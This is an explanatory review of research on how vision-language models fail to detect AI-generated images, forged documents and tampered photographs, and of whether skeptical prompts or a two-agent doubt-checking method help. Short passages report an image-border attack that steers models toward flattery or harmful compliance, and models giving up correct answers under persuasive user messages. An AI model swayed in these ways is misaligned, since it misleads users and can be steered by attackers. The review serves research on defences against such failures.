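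Gao and colleagues call this a hallucination bias, but the problem seems milder on these questions, where LLaVA-1.5 missed more objects in the copies without inventing more. The published accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it confirmed about 91% of the listed objects in the natural pictures and 80% in the copies, and wrongly confirmed absent objects about 11% of the time in both. Some of the missed objects may have been hard to find because Stable Diffusion drew them badly and the filters let them through. When the model described pictures freely, however, invented objects rose from 7.2% of those it mentioned for the natural pictures to 12.1% for the copies.

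The proposed explanation is that the projector maps generated images to slightly the wrong place in the language model's input space. Changing the projector narrowed the gap. If that is right, a trace of the generator did reach these language models, but it caused mistakes without leading them to identify the images as generated.

The effect may matter little now. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found at least one hallucinated word in 58.04% of six models' answers about AI-generated images and 56.07% of their answers about other images. The two groups contain different images and questions, so even the two-point difference may have nothing to do with whether the images were AI-generated.

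### When models override the image

Models often fail to report what an image shows, so they don't simply trust images. Vankadaru and DuTell studied this with pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They counted a picture only if the model gave the expected answer when it saw no image. The main set, WHOOPS, consists of synthetic images. Across the eleven open models, answers matched the image in 64 to 82% of the conflicts and matched the expectation in the rest.

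They blurred the pictures or added noise, and modelled the outcome with two cues:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of expectation) + constant

Strength of expectation is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer with no image present. Both weights, a and b, were reliably positive on ten of the eleven models. The cues' effects add independently, so blurring an image makes the model less likely to accept it whether the expectation is weak or strong. But together the cues account for only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases, too little to predict what a model will do with a particular image.

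The researchers then traced the image's influence through the network. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and components called attention heads copy information from one position in the input to another. Between 53 and 74% of the way up the stack, the evidence for the eagle moves from the positions of the image patches to the position where the model writes its answer. On most models, 20 heads do much of this copying. Disabling them reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, on seven of the eight types of architecture tested. Making a model attend to an image is much harder than making it ignore one. Amplifying the heads threefold made the nine models tested follow only 12 to 33% of the images they had overridden, and the gain was unreliable with a second set of pictures. Sharpening the unexpected object or raising its contrast did not help on any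 of nine models.

Text can also override an image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, selected 920 questions about pictures that all eleven of their models answered correctly. They sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer, using repetition, false logic, claimed expertise or emotional language. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. GPT-4o mini kept 16.3% of its correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6%. GPT-4o resisted arguments fairly well, but its accuracy dropped to 26.4% when the message only repeated the wrong answer. These models are no longer current, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning. The experiment also can't separate trust in text from deference to the user who supplied it.

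Overriding an image can lead a model to accept a fake rather than detect it. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mandela-Bench*, using edited versions of famous photographs and other well-known pictures. These differ from generated images in the sense used here, which are entirely new. They asked 36 models whether each picture was authentic. GPT-5.6 caught 40.9% of the edits and wrongly rejected 4.2% of the originals, for a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about +1.0. By the usual measure, it over-trusted the pictures.

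When researchers replaced a famous person's face in a photograph with a synthetic one and asked who was in the picture, the open model Kimi-K3 still named the original person in 62.1% of its answers. When shown the face alone, it told the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but in those 55 cases it still called the full edited photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. The model seems to have recognised the scene and answered from memory.

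A further test supports that reading. Bao and colleagues cropped photographs that had a wrong person edited in near the edge, removing the familiar composition but keeping the edit. With a caption giving the true event and date, balanced accuracy was higher on the crops than on the full photographs for all 21 models that usually recognised the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the edits. Kimi-K3 rose from 64.4% to 74.6%, and GPT-5.6 from 69.2% to 76.8%. Adding the same caption to the full photographs did not help the models identify what was wrong, so the gain came from making the scene harder to recognise. These models had accepted the fakes because they gave too little weight to what the image showed.

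### What over-trust can mean

"Over-trust" is a fair name for a pattern in one model's verdicts on particular images with a particular prompt, but not for a general attitude to images. The same model may accept a forged photograph and then, when a user objects, deny what a genuine one plainly shows. The term also doesn't explain the pattern, because saying that a model misses fakes because it trusts images by default mostly restates the positive criterion.

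The right remedy depends on why the model accepts the image. If an encoder such as CLIP has lost the difference between real and generated images, telling the model to doubt can only make it flag more of both. If the encoder keeps the difference but the model requires too much evidence before flagging an image, the same instruction could help a good deal. If nobody asked whether the image was real, a plain request to check it may be enough. A model that answers from memory needs to look harder at the image, and telling it to distrust the image might not make it do so.

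Researchers could largely separate the first two cases by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations and comparing its d' on a set of images with the d' of the model's own verdicts on the same images. If the classifier's d' were much higher, the activations would contain evidence that the verdicts don't reflect, and better prompting might improve the verdicts. If both were near zero, no wording would help, and the evidence would have to come from another source.

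## Images made to deceive: fake documents, screenshots and tampered pictures

A test portrait only has to look like a photograph, but a forged notice or receipt must also look like something people trust. It therefore copies the letterhead, columns of figures or poor phone-photo quality typical of real ones. Vision-language models have also learned to associate these features with real documents, and can treat them as evidence that an image is genuine. Researchers at Tsinghua University published *SynCred-Bench* in June 2026 to measure how often this happens. They call the effect "synthetic credibility".

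### Credible form and credible circulation

Credible form is the look of a document that people treat as official or professional. One of the benchmark's generated images is a printed notice falsely announcing that an exam has been postponed. A model called it real because of its "consistent typography, layout, and paper texture".

Credible circulation is the wear an image picks up as people copy, photograph and share it. Another generated image shows a slide on a conference-room screen, with projector glare and people's heads in the foreground. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it a real photograph with 0.97 confidence, citing the glare, the slight motion blur and the audience.

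The researchers had GPT Image 2 make 600 such images, 100 for each of six forms: news layouts, institutional notices, app and web pages, credentials and receipts, charts and dashboards, and exam or admission papers. About half are in Chinese and half in English. Some are clean digital renderings, and others imitate scans, faxes, phone photographs, screen photographs, cropped views or compressed reposts. They discarded images with obvious flaws, so the results apply to fairly careful forgeries.

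The 450 real controls came from web searches, but photographed, cropped and faxed documents are scarce online, so the researchers made some themselves. For instance, they photographed real screens and removed colour and sharpness from documents to make them look faxed. Some controls are therefore altered versions of real material.

The prompt for all 15 models began "You are an AI-generated image detector" and asked for a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. So when a model missed an AI-generated image, it had already been asked to look for one.

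### Fifteen models, six detectors and twenty students

On average, the models caught 31.2% of the generated images and flagged 17.1% of the real ones, but their behaviour varied widely. I calculated d', c and balanced accuracy below from the published rates, with the correction for extreme values.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 2.25 | +0.61 | 82.8% |
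| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% | 2.12 | +0.93 | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 1.40 | +1.84 | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.75 | +1.57 | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.27 | −0.96 | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8% | 8.7% | −0.72 | +1.71 | 46.6% |
| Students, majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% | 0.93 | +0.14 | 68.0% |
| Hive AI (forensic detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 3.01 | +0.82 | 87.1% |

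Llama-3.2-11B has the highest hit rate of the 15 models, but it calls almost everything generated. GPT-5.4 has nearly the same balanced accuracy because it leans too far towards "real". Claude Opus 4.6 is the best of the models by a clear margin, whether its false alarm rate is 4.0%, as in the paper's table, or 5.0%, as in its text. Both Claude models still lean towards "real" here. On portraits, Sonnet 4.6 separated real from generated images about as well as it does here but leaned slightly towards "generated", so the direction of a model's bias can depend on the kind of image and the prompt.

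Qwen3.5-9B and three of the other five open models did worse than guessing, flagging real documents more often than generated ones. This is likely because GPT Image 2 draws tidy documents, while many of the real ones are blurred, cropped or faded. A model that takes these flaws as signs of generation would flag the real documents and miss the generated ones.

The researchers also compared the models with false alarms limited to 5% of real images. If a model was already within that limit, they kept its hit rate. Otherwise they counted a "generated" verdict only above some level of stated confidence, and raised that level until false alarms fell to 5%. The average hit rate then dropped to 10.5%, with the two Claude models accounting for about four-fifths of that. GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 20.7% to zero. This method penalizes models that report nearly the same confidence every time, because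 a stricter cut-off removes most of their "generated" verdicts at once. The 10.5% average reflects how useful the models would be to someone who can tolerate few false alarms, but it is a poor guide to how well they can distinguish generated images from real ones.

Twenty university students judged 100 generated and 100 real images from the same sets, with five students judging each image. Individually, they caught 60.2% of the generated images and flagged 35.8% of the real ones, which gives a d' of 0.62 and almost no bias. GPT-5.4's d' is slightly higher, so it separates these images about as well as a single student does. Most of the gap in hit rates comes from GPT-5.4's criterion. If GPT-5.4 lost only its bias, it would catch about 65% of the fakes but flag about 35% of the real documents, which could well make it less useful to a bank or a newsroom than it is now.

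Forensic detectors did not solve the problem either. At the 5% limit, three commercial detectors averaged 57.6%, with Hive AI well ahead of the other two, and three open detectors averaged less than 5%. One of the open detectors caught 78.7% of the fakes, more than Hive AI, but it also flagged 69.1% of the real images.

### Why glare helps a fake and a fax look hurts it

Simulated wear can make a fake harder or easier for models to catch. For the nine commercial models, the researchers report that making an image look like a photograph of a screen lowered the hit rate by an average of 11.1 points compared with a clean rendering. Cropping lowered it by 10.3 points, and the look of a photographed paper document by 6.5. A scanned look raised it by 4.1 points and a fax look by 9.4, while compression alone made almost no difference. The paper's main results imply a larger drop for screen photographs,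 from about 40% to 17% for the same nine models, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Opus 4.6's hit rate fell from 82.2% to 39.1%, and GPT-5.4 caught none of the 64 screen photographs.

According to the researchers, glare, blur and an awkward angle let the model attribute anything that looks wrong to how the picture was taken. It can attribute a smudged letter to camera movement, for example. The forensic detectors' results support this. All three commercial detectors did better on screen photographs than on clean renderings, by 19 to 22 points. GPT Image 2 had generated these "photographs" entirely, including the glare, and its traces were evidently still detectable. The vision-language models either missed those traces or attributed them to the camera or screen.

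It is less clear why a fax look has the opposite effect, and the study offers little explanation. One guess is that a black-and-white fax lacks the lighting, depth and background that suggest someone took a photo with a phone. Another is that its smeared letters resemble the garbled text that older generators produced. It is also unclear whether the fax look improves detection or just makes models more likely to call any fax "generated", because the study gives a single false alarm rate for all the controls together. If the models also flag real faxes more often, that tendency accounts for some or all of the nine-point difference. The study also had only 49 generated faxes.

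### What the wrong answers cite

When models accepted a fake, 66.1% of their explanations cited a structured layout or template, 61.1% cited the conventions of an app or a screenshot, 46.9% cited typography, and 46.0% cited camera perspective or lighting. Far fewer mentioned a lack of visible flaws. The emphasis varied by model. For example, Grok 4.3 relied on perspective and lighting, while GPT-5.4 relied on coherent content, typography and layout.

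Some of these cues are out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a generated picture of a presentation as real partly because its text was legible, "which is often a struggle for AI". Legible text was good evidence that an image didn't come from an earlier generator, but GPT Image 2 writes clean text, so relying on this cue can now make a forgery more convincing.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Nearly every image in the benchmark also has a layout, so a model explaining a "real" verdict has little else to mention. And because the analysis covers only mistakes, it can't rule out that models cite layout just as often when they correctly accept a genuine document. If they do, the 66.1% doesn't show that layout misled them. A better test would keep the content and remove the letterhead.

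GPT Image 2 made all 600 images, since the researchers found no other generator that could make them reliably at the time. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) reports that existing detection methods also struggle with generated documents in a collection of 27,000 images from 13 generation methods. Even with a single generator, detection rates can vary widely by type of document. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 6,109 images from GPT Image 2 and 5,986 real ones. The model caught 84.7% of the generated receipts and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones, but it caught only 6.9% of the generated tables and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the real ones. A single detection rate for "fake documents" therefore depends heavily on the mix of documents in the test.

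Sharing an image online can also destroy evidence that it was generated, because sharing often involves JPEG compression. The best detector in the same study, a program that looks for patterns between neighbouring pixels, caught 81.2% of the generated images but almost none after ordinary JPEG compression.

### Photographs offered as proof

*Can You Trust What You See?* tests the kind of photographs people submit in small disputes, such as a dented car, spoiled food or a parcel on a doorstep. The researchers at the Université de Montréal collected 200 real ones, avoiding studio-quality pictures. GPT-4o described each photograph, including its poor lighting and clutter, and each of six generators made a picture from every description. This produced 1,200 fakes with the flaws of ordinary snapshots.

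None of the four models labelled any real photograph as generated. They detected between 32.2% (GPT-5.1) and 57.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the generated images. The 136 lay participants detected 65.4% but also mislabelled 35.8% of the real photographs. By the usual formulas, GPT-5.1 has a sensitivity (d') of 2.35 and a response bias (c) of +1.64, against 0.76 and −0.02 for the participants. By these measures, GPT-5.1 distinguishes generated images from real ones much better than people do, but has a much higher threshold for labelling an image as generated.

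That overstates the case. The researchers also combined each verdict with its stated confidence into a graded score, and checked how often a generated image scored higher than a real one. This happened 75% of the time for GPT-5.1 and 69% for people. If the bell curves were equally wide, these figures would correspond to a d' of about 0.95 and 0.70. The two d' estimates roughly agree for people but are far apart for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 used almost only the top of the confidence scale, which makes its graded score coarse. The formulas also assume one bell curve for all generated images, but the hit rates suggest two groups. GPT-5.1 caught 95.4% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 71.8% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but between 1.5% and 17.5% of those from each of the other four generators.

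For the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, GPT-5.1 caught 3 of 200 fakes and Qwen3-VL-235B caught 2. With no false alarms to compare, such counts can't distinguish a very cautious model from a blind one. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better, at 7% and 14%. (In their discussion, the researchers put three of the four models at 5% or below on the two hardest generators. Their results table shows only GPT-5.1 that low on both.)

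The four models also tend to miss the same fakes. 38.8% of the fakes fooled all four, compared with about 10% if the models' errors had been independent. Much of the overlap is probably because some generators make images that are harder for every model to detect. Whatever the cause, a forger whose picture fools one model has a good chance of fooling another with it.

People made different mistakes. They rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on thermal paper. But they sometimes noticed when a scene made no sense. One fake showed burnt toast plated with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models accepted it with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. GPT-5.1 cited the natural textures and small imperfections. It gave stock reasons like these, which would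 fit almost any photograph, in 96% of the cases where it answered "real".

### Documents with one thing changed

A forger can also have a generator replace a total or a date on a genuine document. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study of more than 3,000 receipts and forms that GPT Image 2 had altered in this way. The study is evidently *When the Forger Is the Judge*, a 2026 paper by Wu, Zhou and colleagues. People identified the forgeries 50.1% of the time. The model that had made them called them genuine nearly 85% of the time, and more detailed prompts made it less accurate by leading it into false reasoning.

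A model's failure to recognise its own forgeries is less telling than it seems, because it keeps no memory of the pictures it has produced and so has no special advantage in recognising them. ChannelNews reports no false alarm rate, so it is unknown how well the model tells forgeries from real images. Scam AI, which released the forgeries as a dataset, sells fraud detection and so has an interest in the conclusion.

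In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), from the same company, tested professional reviewers. They replaced the name, address and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents to create packages for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced reviewers, who did not know that anything was forged, returned 132 judgements. Only 14 (10.6%) contained a valid reason for concern, and all 14 involved numbers that did not agree, such as an account number that changed within one statement. The reviewers also complained of cropped-looking transactions and inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. Nobody found a valid reason for concern in the 31 files where the numbers were consistent. The study can't give a detection rate for the profession, because it had only three reviewers and showed them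 no unaltered files, but it does show that appearance is little help in spotting a forgery when most of the document is authentic.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, notes that documents generated from scratch have no real paper, hologram or printing process to check, so a verifier must examine whether the fields and layout are consistent. Vinogradov (2026) is less worried, because the generators tested in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* reproduced the surface look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details. They can both be right, since a chatbot that receives one picture has to rely mainly on the surface look. *TextFake* (2026) assumes that even the surface contains enough evidence. Its prompt directs models to the rendering of individual letters, because a forgery with plausible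 content can still have defective type. This may work for generated text, but it would have been little help with the loan documents, where the editing tool reused the original fonts.

### Tampered photographs

Edited photographs can also be detected either by looking for traces of editing or by checking the content. Bao and colleagues tested models on altered famous pictures, including 148 controls in which the editor swapped in an unnamed bystander or an ordinary object. These controls carry the same traces as the other edits but contradict no known fact. No model's hit rate on them exceeded its false alarm rate by more than seven percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected the edit and correctly identified the object or the contradiction in 79.2% of cases when the inserted object could not have been there, such as a jet airliner in a print from 1900. The figure was 27.5% for people who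 could not have been present and 0.7% for the controls. The models caught tampering almost entirely through what they knew about the scene, so they are unlikely to detect a change to something that nobody has a record of.

A false caption can also discredit a genuine picture. Bao and colleagues gave models photographs with captions that named a different event from the same era, and asked whether what the photographs showed was consistent with what the model knew. GPT-5.6 called 83.9% of the authentic photographs fake, and Gemini 3.8 Flash called 80.6% fake. The models may have been judging the pairing of picture and caption, which was false. But someone could still use a false caption to make a chatbot dismiss real evidence, without altering the image.

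### Altered pixels that steer the model

The images discussed so far might mislead a person in much the same way as a model, by looking like something they are not. An attacker can also alter a model's behaviour by making small changes to an image that a person would think harmless. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) showed that changing only a picture's border could push vision-language models towards flattery, harmful compliance or worse performance, while the photograph inside kept its content. The paper did not test authenticity judgements. The photograph in such a case may be genuine, so a model could correctly answer "real" and still be under the attacker's influence. Telling a model to doubt what an image shows may not help, because the attack does not depend on the model believing it.

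## What a skeptical prompt changes

The simplest remedy for over-trust is to instruct the model to doubt what it sees. *Cognitive Inception* tested such an instruction in November 2025 on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o gave reasons that looked better, but it also labeled almost every image AI-generated.

### Three prompts and the reasons they produced

The first experiment used generated videos from the hard test set that Li, Zhang and Zhou published in *AEGIS* (2025). The set holds 218 real clips and 218 generated ones, made with the video generators Sora and Kling. GPT-4o received one of three prompts. The default prompt was only an instruction to reason about the video. The neutral prompt added that the video could be real or generated. The skeptical prompt was an instruction to question anything it saw and to treat it as deceptive generated content, whether or not it was.

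To score the reasoning, the researchers had a second model, o3-mini, list the distinct "visual elements" that GPT-4o mentioned. An element might be a warped hand or a shadow at the wrong angle. o3-mini made the same kind of list from a reference explanation of why the video was generated, and the researchers compared the two:

recall = elements on both lists / elements in the reference

precision = elements on both lists / elements in GPT-4o's reasoning

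If the reference names four elements and GPT-4o names six, three of them shared, recall is 75% and precision is 50%.

With the skeptical prompt, GPT-4o named the most elements and had the highest recall and precision. Naming more elements tends to raise recall regardless of their quality, but it usually lowers precision, so the longer lists alone don't explain the improvement.

The reference explanations are a weak standard, however. Li and colleagues got them by telling GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, whether each video was real or generated and asking it to explain why. For these videos, GPT-4V therefore started from the same premise that the skeptical prompt gave GPT-4o, that the video was generated. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o had no reason to look for flaws and may have described the street and the people in it instead. Two related models that both assume a video is fake will probably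 name similar flaws, including some that aren't there. The higher scores may mean that GPT-4o noticed more real flaws, or only that it wrote the kind of explanation people expect for a fake.

### What happened to the verdicts

*Cognitive Inception* also compares GPT-4o's verdicts with the skeptical prompt alone to its verdicts with a plain zero-shot question, on the AEGIS set and on videos and images from a second benchmark, Forensics-Bench. Balanced accuracy here is calculated from the published rates.

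| Test set | Prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Plain accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (video) | Zero-shot | 19% | 1% | 59% | 0.52 | 59% |
| AEGIS (video) | Skeptical | 100% | 99% | 51% | 0.34 | 50.5% |
| Forensics-Bench (video) | Zero-shot | 55% | 5% | 74% | 0.73 | 75% |
| Forensics-Bench (video) | Skeptical | 100% | 100% | 53% | 0.35 | 50% |
| Forensics-Bench (images) | Zero-shot | 56% | 2% | 69% | 0.68 | 77% |
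| Forensics-Bench (images) | Skeptical | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0.41 | 50% |

When asked the plain question, GPT-4o called most of the AEGIS videos real. With the skeptical prompt, it called nearly all of them generated, which is no better than flagging every video without looking.

In the image rows, this could easily be mistaken for an improvement. The hit rate rises from 56% to 100%, and plain accuracy rises by one percentage point. Accuracy rises only because "generated" is the right answer for about 70% of the images in the sample.

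The zero-shot rows do show over-trust. They imply a d' of about 1.4 on AEGIS, 1.8 on the other videos and 2.2 on the images, with c between +0.8 and +1.6. GPT-4o's threshold for calling something generated was too high, so it made sense to try lowering it. If the bell curves are equally wide, a threshold midway between them would have given balanced accuracies of about 76%, 81% and 86%, gains of 17, 6 and 9 points with no change in d'. The skeptical prompt moved the threshold far past that midpoint.

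The figures don't show whether GPT-4o's sensitivity (d') changed. Under the skeptical prompt, it judged only two or three of the 218 real AEGIS videos to be real, and almost none of the real items in Forensics-Bench. With so few "real" answers, changing a single one would greatly change the estimate of d'. GPT-4o may still have been able to distinguish the items as well as before, but its answers no longer showed it.

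It is also unclear how the researchers obtained a verdict from the skeptical prompt. In the paper's full method, a second agent checks each doubt, and for GPT-4o one doubt that survives the check is enough to label the item generated. If the researchers kept that rule but removed the check, any doubt would have triggered the label, and hit and false alarm rates near 100% would be almost guaranteed. The paper doesn't give verdicts for the neutral prompt on its own, which would have shown whether merely mentioning generated content shifts the threshold.

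### Why the reasons can improve while the verdicts fail

A constant answer is the logical response to this particular instruction. Someone judging an image should combine the evidence in it with the base rate, b. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the two simply add:

log-odds of "generated" = evidence from the image + ln(b / (1 − b))

When half the images are generated, the second term is zero and the answer depends only on the evidence. At 80% the term is +1.4, and at 99% it is +4.6. The skeptical prompt in effect sets b to 100%, which makes the term infinite, so no amount of evidence that an image is real can outweigh it. The prompt told GPT-4o that everything was fake, and the model answered accordingly. The experiment therefore tests an order to assume forgery, which is much stronger than an invitation to doubt.

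The same instruction can also improve the reasons a model gives. A model that has to explain why a video is fake will look for flaws, and on a generated video some of the flaws it names will match the reference. On a real video it can cite motion blur, compression or an odd shadow just as fluently. The researchers scored the reasons only on generated videos, where looking for flaws helps, but they scored the verdicts on real videos as well.

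Scoring the reasons on real videos would have been more revealing. People who didn't know which videos were generated could have checked whether each flaw GPT-4o named was visible. If the named flaws were visible more often in generated videos than in real ones, the skeptical reasoning would contain useful information that is missing from the verdict. *Cognitive Inception* predicts this and uses a second agent to try to recover that information.

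### Milder wording and newer models

Few studies have tested skeptical prompts on the models of 2026. Most use a single instruction for every model. Kim and colleagues did this for all 19 of theirs, and acknowledge that other instructions could change the scores. A role that hints at suspicion doesn't necessarily make a model suspicious. *SynCred-Bench* called each model an "AI-generated image detector" in its prompt, and most of the models still leaned towards "real". *Can You Trust What You See?* used an expert role and recorded no false alarms. Neither study ran the same images without the role, so the role's effect is unknown.

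Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the widest search through prompts, in *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images*. They combined six system prompts, seven questions and four answer formats into 168 prompts, and tested them with open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,250 real and 1,250 fake images. Accuracy varied greatly with the prompt, although most prompts did reasonably well. Some questions used balanced phrasing to reduce bias, but none of the options they describe plainly instructs the model to doubt. Because half the images were fake, giving the same answer every time would score only 50%, so a more accurate prompt was a real improvement on that mix. The improvement could have come from a better-placed threshold for calling an image fake, from greater sensitivity to the difference between real and fake images, or from both. Wu and colleagues report only accuracy for the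 different prompts, so we can't tell which.

Some researchers now word their prompts to avoid pushing the model toward either "real" or "generated". *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) tells GPT-5.6 Luna that the images come from a mixed pool, that it should not assume any proportion, and that "both mistakes cost the same". It also asks for a probability from 0 to 100, which would allow a comparison across many thresholds. In one experiment, *Beyond Generation* (2026) shows a real and a generated face together and states that exactly one is generated. Suspecting every image doesn't help there, because the model has to choose between the two. These designs help measure how well a model can tell real images from generated ones, but they don't show how prompting it to doubt changes its answers.

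The closest test of how recent models respond to a stated base rate used text, not images. *Represented but misread* asked six open models whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and varied the share of AI texts that the prompt announced. An ideal judge told that the share is 80% instead of 50% would raise the log-odds of "AI" by 1.4 for every text, which changes the criterion but not the sensitivity. The models shifted by less than this before they were trained as assistants, and most shifted by more afterward. If assistants treat images the same way, even an accurate warning that many images are fake would make most of them too suspicious.

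A prompt's wording may affect how well a model distinguishes AI-generated content from human work, as well as its criterion for calling something AI. In pilot work for the same study, four commercial models judged short chat messages under five versions of the prompt. None called more than 16% of the AI-written messages AI under any version. Their confidence ratings varied more. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave ratings that ranked the messages worse than chance under every version. The three larger models' ratings did at least slightly better than chance, by a margin that depended on the version. For Claude Opus 4.6, the chance that an AI-written message received a higher "AI" rating than a human one ranged from 69% to 90% across versions. The pilot used only 61 human messages, so some of that range may be noise, and judging a chat message is a different task from judging a picture.

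To test this properly on images, a researcher would show each model the same real and generated images under several prompts: a neutral one, a mild request for doubt, an instruction to assume the image is fake, and one or two that state what share of the images are generated. Each model would give a graded score, and the researcher would repeat every condition, since some models change many of their answers even when the prompt stays the same. The results would probably differ between models. A mild request for doubt might help a model that accepts nearly every image as real, but it would probably hurt one that already flags too many photographs.

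### Warnings given to people

Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly on people. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants who received no warning were no more likely to notice anything unusual when one of the videos was a deepfake than when all were genuine. Another group watched five videos of the actor Tom Cruise, one of which was a deepfake. They were told that at least one was fake and asked to pick out the fakes. Of the participants who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing. But 78.4% of the whole group flagged at least one genuine video. Because the two groups answered different questions, the experiment can't show whether the warning made people better at telling deepfakes from genuine videos.

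A general call for skepticism has a similar drawback. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) showed 1,012 people 20 true headlines with real images and 20 false ones with generated images. One group first read general tips, such as being skeptical of information and noticing how it makes them feel. A second group first read specific tips for spotting generated images, such as looking for abnormal details and incoherent text. A third group read no tips. Everyone then rated how much they believed each headline, from 0 to 10.

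| Tips | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Median d' | Median time per headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 | 10.3 s |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 | 10.5 s |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 | 12.3 s |

General tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.51 points and in true ones by 0.48. The change in d', which measures how well readers tell true headlines from false ones, was not significant, so the tips mostly made these readers more doubtful of both. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips also made people more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

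Specific tips did raise d' slightly, but they lowered belief in true headlines as much as the general tips did. They also made people spend about two seconds longer on each headline, while the general tips barely changed the time. This suggests that knowing what to look for matters more than being told to be suspicious. However, each person's d' is a rough estimate because it is based on only 40 headlines, and believing a headline is different from judging its image.

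People can be taught to spot fakes without this loss of trust. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons, including written tips, illustrated tips and practice with feedback. The lessons improved detection of fake images by up to 13 percentage points while maintaining trust in real ones. Geissler and colleagues note that earlier lessons on fake images had often made people worse at recognising real ones. The training in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* ran a similar risk because it showed analysts 50 generated images and only seven real ones, but their sensitivity improved without a significant change in their criterion. Unlike a bare warning, both programmes gave people information or practice.

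Examining an image may also make people more discerning, even when nobody asks them to doubt it. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (*Harvard Misinformation Review*, November 2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu had 212 people rate how realistic and surprising each image was, and how strongly it supported its headline. The participants then rated their belief in the headlines. Their average belief in false headlines was 4.14, compared with 4.41 in a separate group of 150 who did not rate the images. Belief in true headlines was almost the same in both groups, at 4.81 and 4.78. This pattern is more promising than the effect of general tips, which lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

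The effect is small, however, and it comes from comparing two experiments, not groups randomly assigned within one. The first group had also seen every image and headline once before rating belief, and the researchers dropped members who didn't return a week later, which may have left a more conscientious group. Longer looks aren't reliably more accurate, either. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, people were right 72.0% of the time in their fastest fifth of answers, at a median of 12 seconds, and 60.6% of the time in their slowest fifth, at about two minutes. They probably spent longest on the hardest images, and the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty.

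## Checking each doubt with a second agent: the Inception method

When GPT-4o was given only a skeptical prompt, it labeled almost every image as generated, but some of the flaws it named may have been genuine. *Cognitive Inception* therefore adds a second agent, another language model with its own instructions, that accepts or rejects each doubt before it can count against the image. The full method, Inception, needs no training or forensic tools. It raised GPT-4o's reported accuracy on all three test sets, but on one of them it made the model much worse at telling real images from generated ones.

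### From a doubt to a verdict

The first agent, the External Skeptic, is a vision-language model with the skeptical prompt. It looks at the image and lists reasons to think that a generator made it. The second agent, the Internal Skeptic, never sees the image. It reads each doubt as text and marks it valid, invalid or suspended. (The paper calls a suspended doubt "epochē", the ancient Greek sceptics' word for withholding judgement.)

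When the Internal Skeptic suspends a doubt, the External Skeptic looks at the image again and raises follow-up doubts, which the Internal Skeptic checks in the same way. The doubts form a tree, with the original list at level 1. In the experiments, the tree stopped at level 3, and any doubt still suspended at that level counted as invalid.

A level-1 doubt counts as valid if the Internal Skeptic accepts either that doubt or any doubt that descends from it. The verdict depends only on how many level-1 doubts are valid:

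m = number of valid level-1 doubts

answer "generated" if m ≥ M, otherwise "real"

The researchers set the threshold M in advance. Here is an invented example, for a picture of a woman at a pavement café:

| Doubt | Level | Internal Skeptic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| A. Her left hand has six fingers | 1 | Suspended: one could be someone else's |
| A1. All six fingers join the same palm | 2 | Valid |
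| B. The lamp post and the table cast shadows in different directions | 1 | Suspended: there could be two light sources |
| B1. No second light source is visible | 2 | Suspended: it could be outside the frame |
| B2. The café window reflects only one light | 3 | Suspended, so invalid at the depth limit |
| C. The street sign is blurred | 1 | Invalid: photographs often have blurred backgrounds |

Doubt A counts as valid because of A1, while B and C fail, so m = 1. The verdict is "generated" if M is 1 and "real" if M is 2. If every look at the image and every check takes one call to a model, this verdict took ten calls, compared with one for a plain question.

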